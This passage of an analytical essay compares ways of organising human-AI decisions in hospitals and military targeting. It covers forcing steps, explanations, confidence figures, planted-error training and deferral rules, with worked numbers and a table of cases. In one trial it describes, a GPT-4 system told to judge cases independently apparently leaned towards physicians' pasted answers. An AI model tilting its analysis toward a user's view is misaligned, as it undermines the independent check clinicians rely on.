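Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and most measured only overall accuracy. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy if its doctors prevented a few disastrous errors. The AI systems tested are also out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the team's disadvantage was no longer clear when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

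However, the disadvantage reappeared in an update on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. In small but encouraging checks, an agent built on another company's model reviewed samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results.

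Evidence from medicine is similar. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. However, an average does not show how a hospital should organise the work, and more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis used the same basic arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides.

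### A first judgment and other forcing steps

Forcing steps make people stop and think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs."

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forcing steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a healthier one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

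| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but they hardly changed overall accuracy. The figures imply that, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once and 67% of the time after a forcing step. Forcing therefore lowered their accuracy in these cases (p) by about 5 points, while raising the share of AI errors they corrected (q) by 19 points. These effects nearly cancel in the team-accuracy formula because the AI was right three times in four.

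If people behaved the same way with an aid that was right 95% of the time, forcing steps would lower their accuracy from about 69% to 65%. The steps would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did at least five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That is plausible for a strike on a building, which an army can usually postpone, but less so for a sepsis alert, where rejecting right advice can also kill. These estimates are rough because the experiment's margins of error are several points wide.

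When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do best in the conditions they trusted and liked least. A hospital that chose its software by a staff satisfaction survey could therefore easily pick the worse design.

Studies of professionals are a better guide to hospital practice than studies of people choosing ingredients online. In *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who had to record a judgment before seeing the AI's advice took no longer than the others, but they rarely changed their minds afterwards. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they missed many useful corrections. Those who saw the advice from the start did only slightly better, because they also accepted the AI's errors. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists always looked for those carefully.

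*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians saw the opinion of a version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answer. On difficult cases, physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. But the group that saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The physicians who answered first had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion, and some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

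In the same trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI was instructed to study the case independently first, but its analysis seemed to lean towards the physicians' answers. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's answer until the software has given its own.

Requiring people to make a judgment before they see the aid's answer makes the most sense when they have good evidence of their own and are about as accurate as the aid. If the aid is much more accurate, the hospital also has to get people to reconsider when they disagree with it, and having already made a judgment can make that harder.

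### Explanations

An explanation should help a person spot a wrong recommendation by showing the faulty reasoning behind it, but it can also be persuasive whether or not the recommendation is right.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, separated these effects in experiments on beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions, with about 100 people in each condition. They chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that the team had a good chance of outperforming either one alone. One group saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review.

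Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers then tried showing arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but were no more accurate overall.

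More fluent language models have not removed the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI but did not make them more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw its explanation. Participants nevertheless became more confident.

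Explanations look more helpful in some studies. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. The 2026 meta-analysis also linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but this could be simply because people more often followed a system that was more accurate than they were.

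Explanations seem most useful when they point to something the person can check. Samu and colleagues describe a study in which causal explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong predictions, but only when the system located the relevant part of the image accurately. In another study, groups given explanations avoided more of the AI's errors than groups without them, but took longer to decide. The highlighted X-rays in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians little to check and did not clearly help.

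### Stated confidence

A person can use an AI system's confidence figures to decide where to focus her attention. The figures are well calibrated if they match the system's record, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judged 82% of beer reviews correctly alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answers and confidence. The AI alone scored 84%, so this is one of the clearer cases of complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. But every group with AI help saw the confidence figure, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from it. Buçinca and colleagues compared AI help with and without the confidence figure and found no significant difference. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no clear effect of stated confidence.

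The AI's confidence figure can still be useful. Among the 50 beer reviews, the 25 on which the AI was less confident included seven of its eight errors. A person who read those 25 carefully could catch most of the AI's mistakes, but would probably accept the one it made with high confidence. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment in which people relied more on wrong advice given with high confidence when the explanation used examples than when it used rules or features.

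People also interpret an AI's confidence figures differently. Of the 90 participants who told Bansal and colleagues that they had used the figure, about a quarter distrusted the AI when its confidence fell below a threshold, usually between 80% and 100% but as low as 65% for some. An institution could set one threshold for everybody, based on the AI's record and the harm each type of error does.

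Users' self-confidence also matters. Samu and colleagues report that when researchers used feedback to align people's confidence with their accuracy, human-AI teams did better than either people or AI alone. However, the method took more mental effort, and only a few experiments support it.

### Practice with planted errors

Training can let people experience an aid's failures rather than only telling them that it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Participants who met a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting the aid's advice. The experiment was small and used a simple programmed aid, but it measured checking directly, which most studies of training do not.

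Training that inserts errors into a decision aid's output may work better than a lecture on automation bias, because it gives people practice in finding contrary evidence. But the errors have to resemble those the aid makes in real use. Analysts who have practised only on blurred images may still accept a sharp image with an outdated label. If the aid fails far more often in training than at work, trainees may also learn to distrust it and reject good advice.

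Organizations can keep testing people with planted errors after training. Airport security services use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards shows the screener whether she caught them. A hospital or a targeting cell could insert wrong recommendations in the same way, provided the system withdrew each one before anybody acted on it.

Such tests also measure q, but they need many planted errors. If staff catch about 70% of them, an evaluator needs roughly 80 to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. Testing a department with that many is practical, but testing one doctor would take a long time, so a hospital should be cautious about ranking individual doctors by the results.

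### Deferral

All of the methods so far have the person judge every case. Deferral divides the cases instead. Let m be the model's expected error on a case, h the person's expected error on it, and c the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. The system should hand the case to the person when

h + c < m

If c is 0.02, for example, the institution will accept up to 50 readings to prevent one error. The rule is related to Chow's 1970 rule, under which a pattern-recognition system rejects a case if the system's chance of error exceeds the penalty for rejection. The deferral rule also accounts for the chance that the person will be wrong.

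Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, of which 800 are easy for the software and 200 are hard. The software errs on 1% of the easy scans and 30% of the hard ones, while a radiologist errs on 8% of each group. With c at 0.02, the radiologist's total is 0.10 per scan (0.08 + 0.02). This is higher than the software's 0.01 on easy scans but lower than its 0.30 on hard ones, so the software should read the easy scans and the radiologist should read the hard ones.

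| Arrangement | Scans the radiologist reads | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 68 |
| Radiologist alone | 1,000 | 80 |
| Deferral with accurate confidence | 200 | 24 |
| Deferral when the software estimates its error on hard scans at 5% | 0 | 68 |
| Deferral when the software estimates its error on easy scans at 15% | 1,000 | 80 |

With accurate confidence, deferral prevents about two-thirds of the errors and cuts the radiologist's reading by 80%. But the rule can use only the software's estimate of m. If the software is overconfident about the hard scans, it doesn't defer them, and nobody catches its 60 errors on them. If it is underconfident about the easy scans, it defers every scan to the radiologist, and its accuracy on the easy ones goes unused.

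Miscalibration is common. The language model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews was accurate, but its confidence figures were so poorly calibrated that the researchers had to correct them using other data. A correction made in one hospital may not hold in another with different patients or scanners. A hospital can detect miscalibration by having radiologists read a random sample of all scans. In the overconfident case, a sample of 200 would contain about 14 software errors, compared with the four or so predicted by the software's estimates.

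Deferral also works only if the person is better than the software at the cases she receives. If she errs on 28% or more of the scans that are hard for the software, handing them over gains nothing. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that a team's gains depend on both how accurate the person and model are and how their errors are related. On real forecasting problems, current models did not meet the conditions for a gain by default, and changing their instructions helped little.

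If people had read only the 25 low-confidence beer reviews and judged 82% of them correctly, they would have made 4.5 errors on average, and the AI would have made one on the rest. Deferral would then have been 89% accurate, the same as people were when they read all 50 with the AI's help. But low-confidence reviews may be harder for people too, which would lower the accuracy.

There is little direct evidence on dividing a task between people and AI, as only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts in advance. Teams in those experiments did better than either alone by 0.22 on average, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 worse to 0.87 better. The 2026 update linked some division of labour to better team performance but did not establish that it was the cause. The MASAI trial is stronger evidence for using a risk score to allocate human effort, although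 a radiologist still read every examination.

### The cases side by side

| Case | When advice arrived | Time to check | Independent evidence | Who could stop the action | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student flight simulation, 1999 | Before any judgment | A glance was enough | Gauges that were always right | The student | Followed 65% of wrong directives and missed 41% of unannounced events |
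| Patriot and the Tornado | Before any judgment | About one minute | Almost none | The crew | Broad criteria labelled a friendly aircraft a missile |
| Lavender, as officers described it | Before any judgment | About 20 seconds | Existed, but officers did not have to examine it | The officer | The check could catch few wrong names |
| Minab school | Before the reviews | Rushed, though the target could not move | Satellite images and an analyst's note | Reviewers and commanders | Nobody corrected an old record |
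| Report on a Chinese ship | Before the analyst wrote the report | Enough to stop the boarding | The original intelligence | The analyst, then other officials | A chatbot's error looked like an analyst's finding |
| West Point experiment | After a first answer | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | The picture | The cadet | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| MASAI breast screening | Score before reading; marks after a first look | About a minute | The image | The radiologist | No net harm found; missed cancers due to low scores not measured separately |
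| Epic's first sepsis model | During other work | Minutes, between other tasks | The patient and test results | The clinician | Missed 67% of cases, and most alerts were false |
| GPT-4 diagnosis trial, 2024 | When the physician asked | About nine minutes per case | The case notes and reference sites | The physician | Scored far below the model alone |
| AI Consult in Nairobi | After the clinician's entry | Part of an 11-minute visit | The patient | The clinician | Fully followed only 20% of red alerts, most of them sound |

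Someone could stop the action in all of these cases, so having that power does not explain why some went better than others. Independent evidence matters more, but only if the person has a reason and enough time to look at it. The failures also differ in direction, so more forcing steps might have helped at Minab but could have made clinicians in Nairobi even less likely to act on good advice.

### Where military and clinical use differ

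Hospitals usually get better feedback on their decisions than armies do. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and a screening programme can count the cancers that doctors find after a negative result. An army may never learn who was in a building it destroyed, and it seldom finds out whether a target it rejected was genuine. Without reliable data on outcomes, it cannot calibrate a model's confidence or tell its staff which of their decisions were wrong. Hospitals also miss some outcomes, since a clinician may not hear what happened to a patient whose alert she dismissed.

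Time pressure varies within both fields, so c in the deferral rule should include the harm done by delay as well as the cost of labour. That harm is usually small when the system is labelling a building, but during a missile attack it can be so great that the system should act on a fairly uncertain label rather than defer.

Unlike software that detects tumours, military software has to deal with an enemy who tries to deceive it. A model may be well calibrated on last year's images and then make confident errors once the enemy has learned which features it relies on. Military users therefore need evidence from a source the enemy cannot easily manipulate in the same way, and they have to recheck during a war whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy. Hospitals face gradual changes in patients and equipment, which are easier to detect through regular sampling.

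Hospitals can also randomise real decisions, as the trials in Sweden and Nairobi did, because many patients receive similar care and researchers can follow what happens to them. An army could not ethically assign real strikes to a weaker check to count the civilian deaths, but it could randomise staff in exercises, where it knows which targets are genuine. One group could see the software's recommendation first and another examine a recent image first, with the same errors planted in both groups' files. The West Point experiment shows that future officers will take part in such research.
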